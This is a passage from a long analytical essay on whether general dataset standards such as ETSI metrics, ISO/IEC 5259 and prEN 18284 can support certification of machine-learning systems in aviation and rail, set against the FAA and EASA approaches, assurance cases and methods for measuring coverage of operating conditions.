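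A recent test of general metrics had the same problem. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes a technical report from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. The report defines 18 metrics, with formulas, covering basic quality, usability, fairness and privacy. The researchers applied the metrics to sensor readings from aircraft engines and to US census data for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year.

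The engine readings scored well because they were complete, accurate and steady over time, which shows that one set of formulas can work on very different data. But whether the readings are suitable for training a system that warns of engine failure depends on how many kinds of failure they include, which the scores do not measure. An engineer would have to compare the readings with a list of the ways that engine can fail.

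In the census data, about 31% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners, and the ETSI report treats a gap of this size as a warning sign of bias. The warning is useful to someone building a lending system. But if the gap existed in the population, a dataset without it would have been less representative. Someone who knows the purpose of the system therefore has to decide whether the gap is a fault.

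Even the word "completeness" has more than one meaning. In ISO/IEC 25012, the older data quality standard on which part 2 of the 5259 series builds, data are complete when every expected field has a value. If a table of signal images had no empty fields but included no snow, it would meet this definition and fail EASA's. A general standard that used the word in the ISO sense could mislead an assessor used to EASA's.

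The AI Act's categories are also coarse for safety work. A system is either high-risk or not, and Article 10 applies the same wording to software that ranks job applicants and to a surgical robot. Developers can account for the difference between such systems in their risk management, for which CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard. SIST's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the Slovenian edition of that draft. But the Act has no equivalent of aviation's graded levels from DAL D to DAL A.

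This is a weakness of Article 10 more than of general standards. The Data Safety Guidance has graded levels and serves all sectors. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, has used SIL 1 to SIL 4 for decades. prEN 18284 could link its requirements to a similar scale, although the scope DIN has published does not mention one.

### Would a safety authority accept it?

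A general standard can have official standing under the AI Act but little influence with a rail or aviation authority. When the EU cites a standard under a law, the presumption of conformity applies only to that law's requirements. If the EU cites prEN 18284 under the AI Act, the maker of the surgical robot will benefit directly, but a maker of aircraft equipment will still have to satisfy EASA. The FAA has no duty to consider a European harmonised standard.

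Reports from China suggest wider acceptance than there is. *China-Led International Standard Becomes a Key Technical Reference for More Than 30 European Countries* (Yicai, 2026) reports an announcement by China's data agency that European bodies had adopted part 4 of ISO/IEC 5259 as a reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules. Chinese experts had led the work on part 4. The announcement probably means that CEN and CENELEC have adopted it as a European standard, since they have members in 34 countries and had put it out for consultation in November 2024. Such adoption makes the text available as a national standard across Europe, but it does not create a presumption of conformity or bind a safety authority.

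Machinery is the best example of a sector with serious physical hazards where general standards gain legal weight. Until the EU has AI standards for machinery, a machine that complies with the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act will be presumed to conform to the AI requirements in machinery law. Lawmakers were therefore willing to use general standards in this sector, at least temporarily. The rule has no effect on datasets yet, because the EU has not cited a standard on them.

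An authority could also accept a general standard for part of the evidence. EPSF might accept that a railway developer's records and version control meet prEN 18284, but still ask for separate proof that the images represent French lines in winter. This would save some work, but the developer would still have to provide the hardest evidence in the usual way.

### A common core with sector supplements

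Supporters of a general standard can reply that it does not have to contain every number. It could set the common rules and let each sector add its own thresholds and levels of rigour. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 5259 already invites organisations to adapt its reference process, and a sector committee could do this once for its whole industry. For the railway signal reader, the division might look like this:

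| Rule in the common core | Addition in a railway supplement |
|---|---|
| Specify the conditions that the data must cover | A list of signal types, weather and light levels, with a minimum number of approaches for each |
| Write labelling instructions and check the results | Independent labelling of every image at SIL 4, and of a sample at SIL 1 |
| Keep training and test data independent | No approach to the same signal on the same journey in both sets |
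| Record every change to the data | The period for which the railway must keep the records |
| Review the dataset when conditions change | A review whenever the railway introduces a new kind of lamp |

EU lawmakers have chosen a version of this approach. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and their sector's law together. These are to build on the harmonised standards for both, and the stated aims include less duplicate testing, documentation and assessment. The regulation does not estimate the savings. The new standards will help makers of medical devices and lifts more than makers of trains, because most of the Act does not apply to Section B products such as trains.

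IEC 61508 is an encouraging precedent in some respects. The railway and car industries both adapted its general principles, so neither had to invent functional safety from scratch. But each then wrote a large standard of its own. The car industry replaced SIL 1 to 4 with ASIL A to D, and a supplier can't simply transfer evidence from one industry to the other. Civil aviation developed its software standards separately. If dataset standards followed the same course, the common core would provide shared ideas but few of the savings its supporters expect.

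A core with supplements would work better if the sectors agreed to refer to the common rules without rewriting them, as ED-324 does with DO-178C. The committees would have to decide, among other things, what happens when the core changes. A railway that has approved a dataset under the first edition would not want to repeat its checks just because the second edition added rules on poisoned labels. A supplement could avoid this by naming a particular edition, though sectors might then use different editions for years.

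This arrangement is more convincing than a single standard that tries to meet every need, and it gives the sector committees most of what they want. But it still depends on each sector writing its own supplement. Until the railway committee wrote one, the developer of a signal reader would have no agreed minimum for foggy images and no rule for SIL 4.

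## The view that the finished system should be judged, not the data process

Dataset standards, whether general or written for one sector, mainly produce process evidence, which shows how people developed a system. Some regulators and manufacturers prefer product evidence, which shows how the finished system behaves. For the railway signal reader, a log of who labelled each image is process evidence, and the error rate on new images of red signals is product evidence.

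### The case for judging behaviour

A developer can handle data well and still produce a poor model. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study by General Electric engineers, describes a small neural network for aircraft that have just landed. The network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and at what angle it is pointing. Its creators used images from a flight simulator, with about 45,000 training images each for morning, afternoon, overcast weather and night. On the test images, a combined measure of the squared errors was between 2.7 and 3.7 for the three daytime conditions but 15.7 for night.

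An auditor who counted the training images would have found nothing wrong, because night had slightly more images than any other condition. Training a network on night images alone gave a worse night score of 21.6.

Rules written too early could also make poor practice compulsory. DO-178C dates from 2011 and still applies, so a mistake in a dataset standard might last for many years. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a single guideline on the evidence for every AI application "might not be feasible, usable, or appropriate", because applications vary widely and there is little experience with them. For example, a rule requiring developers to control all their training data might have looked sensible in 2020, but it would now exclude ready-made models from outside suppliers, which EASA is willing to consider.

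Supporters of this view also want authorities to treat ML like any other technology. In a set of slides titled *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, Pham (2025), the FAA's chief AI adviser, points out that the requirements for a component do not depend on how its developer chooses to build it, and argues that the way they are verified should not either. AIA, the US aerospace industry association, wants authorities to evaluate AI by its role in the whole system, and opposes stricter safety requirements for ML than for conventional systems with the same risk. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but the principle is reasonable, because a wrong altitude is equally dangerous whether it comes from a neural network or a handwritten program.

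Conventional certification, however, does not judge the finished system alone. DO-178C requires reviews, traceability and code coverage as well as tests of behaviour, partly because nobody can test a flight computer for long enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. If ML developers only had to demonstrate good behaviour, they would have less to prove than other software developers.

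### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA is concerned that the draft of ED-324 emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, in meetings with industry, has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its operational requirements. For each system, applicants would have to write requirements based on these characteristics, then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The examples in the table are invented.

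| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for a signal reader |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | Share of labelled images for which the model reports the right state |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs, both inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Tests on ordinary signals, and on types of signal that the ODD excludes |
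| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Estimated error rate on new images |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's output is | A range that probably contains the true error rate |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Share of answers that change when engineers brighten the images by 5% |
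| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the domain of valid inputs | Number of images for each combination of light, weather and distance |

Data completeness is a property of the dataset and cannot be measured by running the model. The FAA includes it because the data define the model's intended behaviour. Pham also treats completeness across the ODD as important for reliability, and warns that too many samples from one part of it can shift a model or bias an analysis.

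Other characteristics depend on data less directly. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make errors on 2% of the images. Engineers can measure sensitivity without labels, but they still need realistic images to start from.

The FAA's approach therefore requires much of what Picard and colleagues put in a DRS, such as a list of conditions and a way to check that the data cover them. It differs from EASA's mainly in how much the authority wants to know about how the data were produced. The FAA's roadmap also supports the industry standards work of SAE's AI committee and proposes another standard for black-box validation, which means testing a model without examining its internal workings. The roadmap restricts this testing to systems for which it is adequate, but doesn't specify which ones.

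### A neural network that recommends cruising altitudes

The best example of the FAA's approach is a project by Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots. A conventional algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network. Collins and the FAA treated the function as a low-stakes trial. It only gives advice, which the pilots can ignore, and its design assurance level is low (DAL D).

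Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, it covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and its ODD
- the datasets, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including the tools and parameter choices
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function

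The FAA and Collins then used an issue paper, which records a certification question and how the two sides have agreed to resolve it, to settle how the new kinds of evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. The approved paper gives a means of compliance for this network under several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, the FAA did not relax its demands.

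The case shows that a developer and an authority can agree on evidence for an ML component without a dataset standard or a new regulation. Collins still had to describe its datasets and how it prepared them, so the case does not show that the data process is irrelevant. Another company could not easily copy the data evidence, since the published account doesn't give the size of the datasets or the thresholds the FAA accepted. In conference slides, Collins Aerospace (2023) listed how to assess the completeness and representativeness of datasets as an open challenge.

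Several features made this case much easier than that of a signal reader. At DAL D, a developer has to meet only 26 of the 71 objectives in DO-178C. These do not include measuring code coverage or tracing requirements to the code, so two of the main difficulties with neural networks largely disappear. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) therefore concludes that a low-criticality ML system can meet all the objectives that apply to it, given certain assumptions about the development process.

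The conventional algorithm also gives correct answers, so Collins could in principle use it to label as many examples as needed and to check the network anywhere in the ODD. No algorithm can do this for a photograph of a signal in fog, so a person has to supply the label or find the signal's true state in the railway's records. Passengers on an automatic train also cannot correct a missed red signal, whereas a pilot can reject a strange altitude.

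The FAA itself does not claim that the DAL D approach is enough for critical functions. In 2024 it estimated that internationally harmonised methods for highly critical systems with fixed models might be possible in three to five years, if industry and government did focused research.

### An argument for a DAL A runway system

For more critical systems, the FAA and NASA are exploring assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers can choose the evidence that suits the system but must explain why it supports the conclusion. NASA took a similar approach in a 2024 report, first identifying the evidence needed for ML components in aircraft and then suggesting how a certification process might use it.

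The FAA's roadmap bases its version of this view on three Overarching Properties. "Intent" means the defined behaviour correctly and completely reflects what people want. "Correctness" means the system behaves as defined in foreseeable conditions. "Innocuity" means anything in the system beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect. Picard and colleagues apply "innocuity" to datasets, but the roadmap applies it to the finished product.

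Paul and colleagues used these properties to write an argument for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The system has three cameras, each connected to an input filter and a neural network. The filters reject images unlike the training data. The flight management system then combines the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The engineers assumed DAL A because wrong steering could be catastrophic.

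They started with the hazards, including a "hazardously misleading" estimate of the aircraft's position, which could steer it off the runway. To reduce this risk, they required the training data to include altered images covering every known variation that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions, apart from deliberate attacks. This gives the assessor a direct link from a possible accident to the contents of the dataset, and the DDS has no such link. But "every known variation" is as open to interpretation as anything in the DDS, and the requirement doesn't cover variations that nobody has thought of.

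Paul and colleagues also call for two logically independent datasets, one for development and one for final qualification. They want this partly to prevent data leakage and partly because assessors who have seen the development data may be biased towards passing or failing the model.

They could not demonstrate innocuity by inspecting the network, so they looked for ways it could fail and added protection elsewhere. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This should catch a fault that affects the cameras differently, but it might miss a weakness shared by all three networks, such as poor performance at night, because they could all produce the same wrong position.

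The study shows how to structure an argument for a DAL A system, but not that such a system could be approved. Its premises are general, and each project must decide what evidence would satisfy them. The only data came from a simulator and one runway. The study is not FAA policy, and Paul and colleagues say their method needs further work before it is robust and practical.

### The data stage of AMLAS

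AMLAS, the guidance from the University of York, gives more detailed instructions for building such a case. It has six stages, from defining the scope of the work to deploying the model, and the third is about data. By then, the developers have already turned the system's hazards into safety requirements for the model. For a signal reader, one might be that the model must recognise a red signal from 300 metres even when a branch covers part of it. The data stage then has four steps:

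1. **Data requirements.** The developers specify what data the safety requirement calls for and justify their choices. The requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Here they might specify images of partly hidden signals from 300 metres, a minimum number for each type of signal, and a maximum rate of labelling errors.
2. **Data generation.** They collect or create the data and keep a log of their decisions, such as why they used synthetic branches. They produce one dataset for development, another for the developers' own tests and a third for independent verification. The developers do not have access to the verification data.
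3. **Data validation.** They check all three datasets against the requirements and explain any shortfall. If there are too few images of a rare signal, they must collect more or justify the gap.
4. **Data argument.** They complete a template that links the claim that the data are sufficient to the requirements, the log and the validation results.

An assessor can challenge any step in this argument. For example, the assessor might accept that the dataset contains 500 images of partly hidden signals but reject the claim that synthetic branches look enough like real ones.

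The first three steps closely resemble the DRS, data collection and the DVP in Picard and colleagues' proposal. The main addition is an explicit argument for why the data are good enough for a particular safety requirement. AMLAS sets no general minimum for the amount of data, so developers face the same hard decisions as they do with the other approaches. An assurance case can therefore contain a full set of dataset requirements, and a dataset standard could supply the evidence for part of the case.

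### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, mainly covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists topics that the safety case must address, along with common mistakes, but doesn't prescribe a development process. It grades the items from mandatory to recommended, and developers can leave out some of the lower-graded ones if they explain why.

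The safety case must address whether the training and validation data cover the ODD well enough, including rare objects and events. It must also address label quality, gaps and biases in the data, and the separation of training data from validation data. Companies must update the case as they learn from experience on the road.

Under UL 4600, the maker of a delivery robot might argue that its dataset needs no motorway scenes because the robot can't leave the pavement. With a fixed list of required scenes, it might have to collect them anyway. The disadvantage is that UL 4600 has no pass mark, so a company could address every topic with weak evidence. The assessor would then have to notice, for example, that 50 images of wheelchair users are too few.

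### Inconsistent decisions and dependence on assessors

Case-by-case approval can lead to inconsistent decisions. One team at an authority might accept a test set with 300 night landings, while another demands 3,000 for a very similar system. The second system's developer might never find out, because the FAA does not normally publish issue papers, which often contain confidential information.

Complaints about issue papers extend beyond AI. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan U.S. bill to speed up approval of new aircraft such as electric air taxis. The bill would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers, using industry standards as much as possible and creating stable policy where practicable. Congress was still considering it in August 2026.

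The FAA can reply that individual decisions are only the first stage. In its roadmap, it planned position papers for early 2026 that would draw on several projects to set policy for particular uses of ML. Advisory circulars, which give general guidance on compliance, would follow at an unspecified date. The FAA thus disagrees with supporters of an early standard mostly about timing. It wants to gain experience before writing general rules, and it accepts some inconsistency in the meantime.

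Assurance cases also depend heavily on the people who assess them. An assessor who knows little about ML could run a program that counts night images, but might struggle to judge whether an argument about synthetic images is sound. EPSF has no knowledge of ML, and the FAA concedes in its roadmap that it can't rely on its conventional aviation experience. The FAA has hired a chief adviser and several certification specialists with AI experience, but smaller authorities may not be able to do the same.

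A structured safety argument, or assurance case, may at least reveal weaknesses that a list of process objectives misses. In *ML meets aerospace* (2024), Luettig, Akhiat and Daw applied both EASA's guidance and the Overarching Properties to a system that automatically detects devices connected to an aircraft's computers. They met key objectives in EASA's guidance, though many objectives did not apply to their system. The Overarching Properties helped them find several "defeaters", or reasons why an argument for safety might fail. But they were researchers in the field, and a less experienced assessor might not find the same defeaters.

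### Tests that rest on a dataset

Judging the finished system doesn't remove the need for dataset rules, because tests of behaviour also need data. Paul and colleagues could see that the runway network performed poorly at night only because the test set had 6,652 night images in a separate group. The network's average error measure was about 6.4 over the whole test set, but would have been 3.2 without the night images.

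A Swiss certification scheme depends on data in the same way. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues sort its means of compliance into process, documentation and technical methods, and identify 95 technical methods for testing models. They planned to add objectives for data governance later. But the scheme already calls for applicants to define the expected performance on training, validation and test sets, and an assessor can't interpret those figures without knowing what the sets contain.

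One reply is that engineers can analyse a finished network mathematically instead of relying only on examples. A tool might prove that no small change in brightness moves the estimated position by more than a metre. The runway network's creators wanted to use one such tool, Marabou, and made this practical by reducing each image from 32,768 pixels to 128 values. A proof about the resulting network would therefore not apply to one that uses full camera images. A proof of stability also doesn't show that the network's original estimate was correct.

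Another reply is that engineers can supervise the model in service. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the system's output and switches to a simpler backup if the output seems wrong. The FAA's roadmap raises the question of why a backup that can guarantee safety should not be the primary system. For a train, braking is usually safe, but a train that braked all the time would make the service useless. The monitor is the harder problem because it has to detect when the signal reader is wrong without being able to read the signal itself. If engineers train another network to do this, that network will need a dataset too.

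*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports on FAA-sponsored research from 2021 to 2024 and evaluates run-time assurance and methods for testing and verifying ML. Released in June 2026, it still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. The recommendation covers AI standards in general, so it does not favour a separate dataset standard over ED-324, but it counts against the idea that existing rules and better tests would be enough for critical systems.

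A more modest version of the product view would limit strict dataset rules to the test set. An authority would check the test set's coverage, labels and independence, and let developers train their models as they liked. EASA already allows something similar for ready-made models, and ED-324 may do so for less critical applications. Checking only the test set would probably be enough for a system that counts empty seats. For a SIL 4 signal reader, a test set of practical size could not show that the failure rate was low enough, so the authority would also need evidence about the training data.

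## Whether a dataset can be shown to cover its operating conditions

Picard and colleagues, EASA and the FAA disagree about how to approve ML systems, but they all want data that cover the system's operating conditions. An authority can enforce that requirement only if developers can list the conditions and an assessor can check the data against the list. If they can't, a dataset standard can require little more than a reasoned explanation, which developers could just as well put in an assurance case.

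### Finding the relevant conditions

Picard and colleagues would base the dataset specification first on the experience of people who already do the job. Train drivers know that speed and changes in contrast make signals harder to read, so the specification should cover both, even though they may matter much less to a model. Other conditions can affect a model but not a driver. Temperature doesn't affect how a driver reads a signal, but a hot camera sensor produces more random specks in the image. A driver would ignore them, but they alter the pixel values that a network uses and so may change its output.

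Experience alone can miss such conditions, so Picard and colleagues also trace the light from the signal to the sensor. Because the model's only input is an image, a condition can affect the answer only by changing the image. Engineers also examine the mechanical links from camera to train, train to track, and track to ground. A banked curve, for example, tilts the signal in the image.

This method is good at finding conditions but can't rank them by importance. Engineers may write the specification before anyone has chosen the algorithm, so they can't yet test whether tilt matters more than rain. Picard and colleagues suggest refining the specification alongside the model. That is sensible, but developers who revise their criteria after seeing the model's results could drop the conditions it handles badly. A standard could let developers add conditions freely but require a justification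 for every removal.

The runway study by Cappi, Cohen and colleagues shows how to turn physical conditions into properties of an image. They described a landing with six parameters: the distance to the aiming point (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), the vertical and sideways angles of the approach, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. Engineers can use these parameters and the camera's geometry to work out where the runway may appear in the image and what shape it will have. No similar formula exists for weather. Engineers might express mist as a range of contrast and brightness, but they would have to justify that translation.

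The researchers also narrowed the ODD several times. The runway had to be fully visible and have standard threshold markings, with no second runway that the aircraft might be approaching. Each restriction made coverage easier to show but the system less useful. A claim of full coverage therefore means little until an assessor knows what the developers excluded.

### Too many combinations

Conditions also act together. Suppose engineers identify ten conditions for the signal reader and divide each into three values, such as no rain, light rain and heavy rain. This gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At 200 images each, the dataset would need about 11.8 million images, and a train might not meet some combinations for years. The landing study has only six parameters, but dividing each into ten ranges would give a million combinations, without counting differences in weather or airport.

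A common shortcut is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from different conditions, such as heavy rain and low sun, to appear together somewhere in the dataset. Ten conditions with three values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 405 combinations to cover. One image covers 45 of them, and 15 well-chosen images could cover them all. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters under its objective LM-16.

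Pairwise coverage gives no assurance about three or more conditions at once. A model might cope with any two of rain, darkness and a sharp curve, yet fail when all three occur together. Requiring every combination of three conditions would raise the number of combinations the dataset must contain from 405 to 3,240.

Combined conditions can cause failures that separate tests miss. *M³-Test* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, changing each request in single ways and in combinations. A model could fail fewer than one in a hundred of the combined tests, yet a quarter of the requests that had passed the single tests would fail under at least one combination. Milder combinations also exposed different failures from the most extreme ones, so testing only the extremes was not enough. A signal reader that copes with heavy rain and strong glare might likewise fail in light rain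 and moderate glare, although the effect could be much larger or smaller for railway images.

Engineers can also exclude combinations that cannot occur. If night rules out two of the three levels of sun glare, the total falls from 59,049 to 45,927. This leaves no gap in coverage when physics makes a combination impossible, but people can be wrong about what will happen on a road. Rabe gives a crossing car on a highway as an example of a scenario to remove. Cars do occasionally cross highways, for instance after a crash, and a developer who had excluded this scenario would have no data on it.

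Another answer is to weight conditions by hazard, so that developers collect the most data where a mistake would do the most harm. This gives up coverage of combinations that seem harmless, and the developers have to judge the hazard before they know how the model fails. A weighted score can also hide a serious gap. *WM-Cov* (2026), which is about simulated driving tests, combines the two kinds of coverage like this:

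coverage = α × (weighted average for single conditions) + (1 − α) × (pairwise coverage)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between coverage of single conditions and coverage of pairs. Suppose the signal reader's ten conditions have equal weight, α is 0.5, and the dataset contains everything except snow, which is one of three kinds of weather. Coverage is 96.7% for single conditions and 93.3% for pairs, so the dataset scores 95% even though it has no images of snow. Giving weather a higher weight would lower the score, but developers would only do so if they already suspected a problem with snow.

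In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) raises a different objection to choosing tests by combination. Engineers can't reliably estimate overall accuracy from the results unless they know how often each combination occurs. In Wiesbrock's example, the same program scores 94% or 86% depending on the mix of cats and dogs in the test set.

Wiesbrock therefore attaches probabilities to a structured description of the ODD, using automatic trains as the example. Because nobody could estimate 59,049 probabilities one by one, engineers specify how often each value occurs, which takes 30 numbers for ten conditions, and describe known dependencies, such as snow being more likely in cold weather. An algorithm then calculates the remaining probabilities. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in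 which purely combinatorial selection proved insufficient, and Wiesbrock writes that even rough statistical models did significantly better.

Weighting by frequency still leaves rare conditions with few test images, and the calculated probabilities are reliable only if the engineers described the dependencies correctly. Developers can use both methods, choosing what to collect by combination and then weighting the test results by frequency. They must still decide how finely to divide each condition. Wiesbrock wants them to keep dividing until the model's failure rate is about the same throughout each box, but concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources.

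### Attempts to check data against an ODD

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues checked the completeness of their landing dataset mainly by plotting it. The training images came from randomly chosen positions that filled the whole approach cone, and the airports were spread around the world. The plots did not show combinations of conditions, such as steep approaches to airports surrounded by snow. They did show that the runway took up a large part of the picture in very few images, so a model trained on the dataset would see few examples of the last moments of a landing, when there is least time to correct a mistake. The researchers said this gap needed further investigation.

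Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a condition is missing in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*. An ontology is a structured description of things and the relations between them. They used public knowledge bases to build one that divides emergency vehicles into six types, including police vehicles and tow trucks. A second ontology lists image qualities such as fog, motion blur and how much of the vehicle is hidden. They then used database queries to count the labelled images for each entry.

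The researchers had planned to include 84 images of each type of vehicle, but some images showed more than one type, so emergency medical vehicles ended up in 103. They discovered the imbalance through a simple count, which modestly supports the idea of checking a dataset against a written specification.

The researchers trained the same kind of detector on three datasets of 504 images. The detector trained on the full dataset recognised 15 of 16 tow trucks, while the one trained without tow trucks recognised none. On 15 foggy images, the detector trained on the full dataset was right ten times, and the one trained without fog was right six times.

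The tow-truck result was almost inevitable, because a detector can't report a type of vehicle that never appears in its training labels. The fog result is more interesting, but the evidence for it is much weaker. A difference of four images could be chance, and the full dataset had only 20 foggy images, most with artificial fog. Training on the full dataset did not give clearly better overall results either. The detector trained without fog found a smaller share of the vehicles (46% against 59%), but a larger share of its detections were correct (74% against 41%).

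The six vehicle types and eight image qualities allow 34,992 combinations, so the dataset's 504 images can cover at most about 1.4% of them. The published checks also counted each quality separately, so they would not have revealed whether every foggy image showed a fire engine. Vonderhaar and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the poor overall performance of their detectors and the assumption that all six vehicle types are equally common on real roads.

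Rabe's proposal could deal with combinations directly. It represents the ODD as a set of scenarios, each made up of the vehicle's possible movements, those of other road users, and the surroundings, such as a highway with at least 500 lux of light. Developers link each scenario to the data items that show it, then check three properties:

- Completeness: the dataset covers the scenarios in the ODD.
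- Sufficient support: each scenario has a minimum number of data items.
- Support distribution: the data represent the ODD without bias.

These properties would separate faults that a single score combines. However, Rabe does not specify the minimum number, and a detailed ODD could have as many scenarios as the signal reader has combinations.

The proposal also has no published results yet. Rabe writes in the abstract that the method lets developers shrink a dataset substantially while preserving performance, but testing this on the public driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes is still one of the paper's next steps, as is testing with different kinds of network.

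Checking a dataset against a list of conditions cannot reveal a condition missing from the list. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues that could help: the share of the ODD that the recordings cover, and the share of the recordings that fit the catalogue of scenarios. If a railway's recordings included a signal wrapped in plastic during track works, and no scenario matched it, the second measure would fall and the engineers would know that their catalogue had a gap. The second measure detects only differences that someone notices when sorting the recordings, so it would probably not reveal the effect of a hot sensor.

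### Measuring the match

EASA has looked for practical ways to assess whether a dataset is complete and representative through MLEAP, a two-year research project carried out by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They considered more than 80 references and tried the most promising methods on aviation data. The results, in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), offer little support for putting a simple test in a standard. Almost no tools exist specifically for assessing completeness or representativeness, and none of the methods tested could isolate the factors that influence these properties. Some methods gave useful information about tables and images, but experiments with speech data did not.

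The consortium noted that developers can measure representativeness objectively only if they know how often each condition occurs in practice, and they usually don't. Adding rare cases for the model to learn from also makes a dataset less representative, though a separate test set eases this conflict.

The consortium described data quality management as an immature field and advised developers to combine several methods and treat the results "with some trepidation". It recommended checking the data before training and doing further checks with the trained model afterwards. This recommendation counts against a standard that relies only on inspecting the dataset. EASA (2024) used the project's first findings in its Issue 02 guidance and expected the final report to support its rulemaking and work on ED-324.

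Stefani and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, have since tried to supply numbers. They used 1.97 million rows of simulated data from two neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending. For each input, they divided the permitted range into bins, usually 100, and checked how many contained data. They then compared the data with a target distribution in two ways:

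- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence adds up P × log(P/Q) over the bins, where P is the target share of a bin and Q the observed share. It rises sharply if a bin that should contain data is empty.
- Cramér's V is the square root of χ²/n, where χ² is the result of a chi-squared test and n the number of data items. It measures the overall size of the mismatch.

Both are zero for a perfect match. The researchers proposed their own rating scales, because EASA sets no thresholds.

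| Input | Bins with data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| Relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

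The altitude data filled about 90% of the bins but clustered around zero, while the target distribution was much more spread out. An assessor who looked only at the share of bins filled would have missed this mismatch. With so much data, the ordinary chi-squared test rejected even the fit for time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly.

But the altitude data may have been better than their rating. The researchers had no real flight records, so they relied on expert judgement and assumed a broad, bell-shaped distribution. They acknowledge that real encounters cluster around small altitude differences, and that their assumption partly explains the poor rating. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the data or the target distribution is wrong.

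The two measures can also give good scores to a dataset that lacks a rare condition. In the earlier example where snow makes up 0.1% of operation, a dataset with no snow but otherwise in proportion would have a KL divergence of about 0.006 and a Cramér's V of about 0.03. Stefani and colleagues class values this low as excellent, but they avoid the problem by requiring data in every bin before anyone calculates the scores. This is a good rule for a standard, although one item per bin is far too few to estimate an error rate.

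Their method still examines each input separately. If half the images in a dataset show rain and half show night, both proportions could match the target even if no image showed rain at night. The researchers leave combinations to a separate check, so a developer's dataset would have to pass both.

### Synthetic images as evidence of coverage

A simulator can fill gaps in a dataset that would take years to fill with a camera. Abbaspour and colleagues describe synthetic data as a way to obtain rare or hazardous scenes at scale. One dataset they discuss, Adver-City, uses a driving simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds heavy fog and intense glare. The simulator produces these images without a real crash and can label them automatically.

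For the same reason, synthetic images can make a coverage score almost meaningless. A developer who controls the simulator can produce an image for every combination on the list, so 100% coverage shows only that the developer ran the simulator for each one. The simulator also varies only what its programmers included, so if they left out dirt on the lens, none of the images will show it, however many the developer generates.

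The landing dataset has examples of such differences. In the real images, the runway tended to appear towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras sat in the cockpit. Parts of the cockpit could also hide a corner of the runway, which never happened in the synthetic images. The researchers found these differences because they had some real images to compare with the synthetic ones. They later added a second simulator that can vary the weather and lighting, but that does not show that a neural network would respond to its fog as it would to real fog.

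Synthetic images should therefore count differently in training and testing. Unrealistic training images may waste training time or teach the model something wrong, but a good test on real images can reveal the damage, whereas unrealistic test images could hide it. A developer who wants to count synthetic fog towards test coverage should first collect some real images of fog and show that the model makes similar errors on both. This would take fewer real images than covering every combination of conditions with them. Even this may be impossible for events too dangerous to record, such as a collision, and the developer would have to rely on similar events that are safe to stage.

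### Whether better coverage means fewer failures

A standard has little reason to demand a high coverage score unless high scores lead to safer systems, and there is little evidence that they do. Vonderhaar and colleagues showed, unsurprisingly, that leaving a whole type of vehicle out of the training data makes a detector miss it. In General Electric's runway study, however, night had the most training images and also the largest errors. Counting images can show that a condition is missing, but not how difficult it is for the model.

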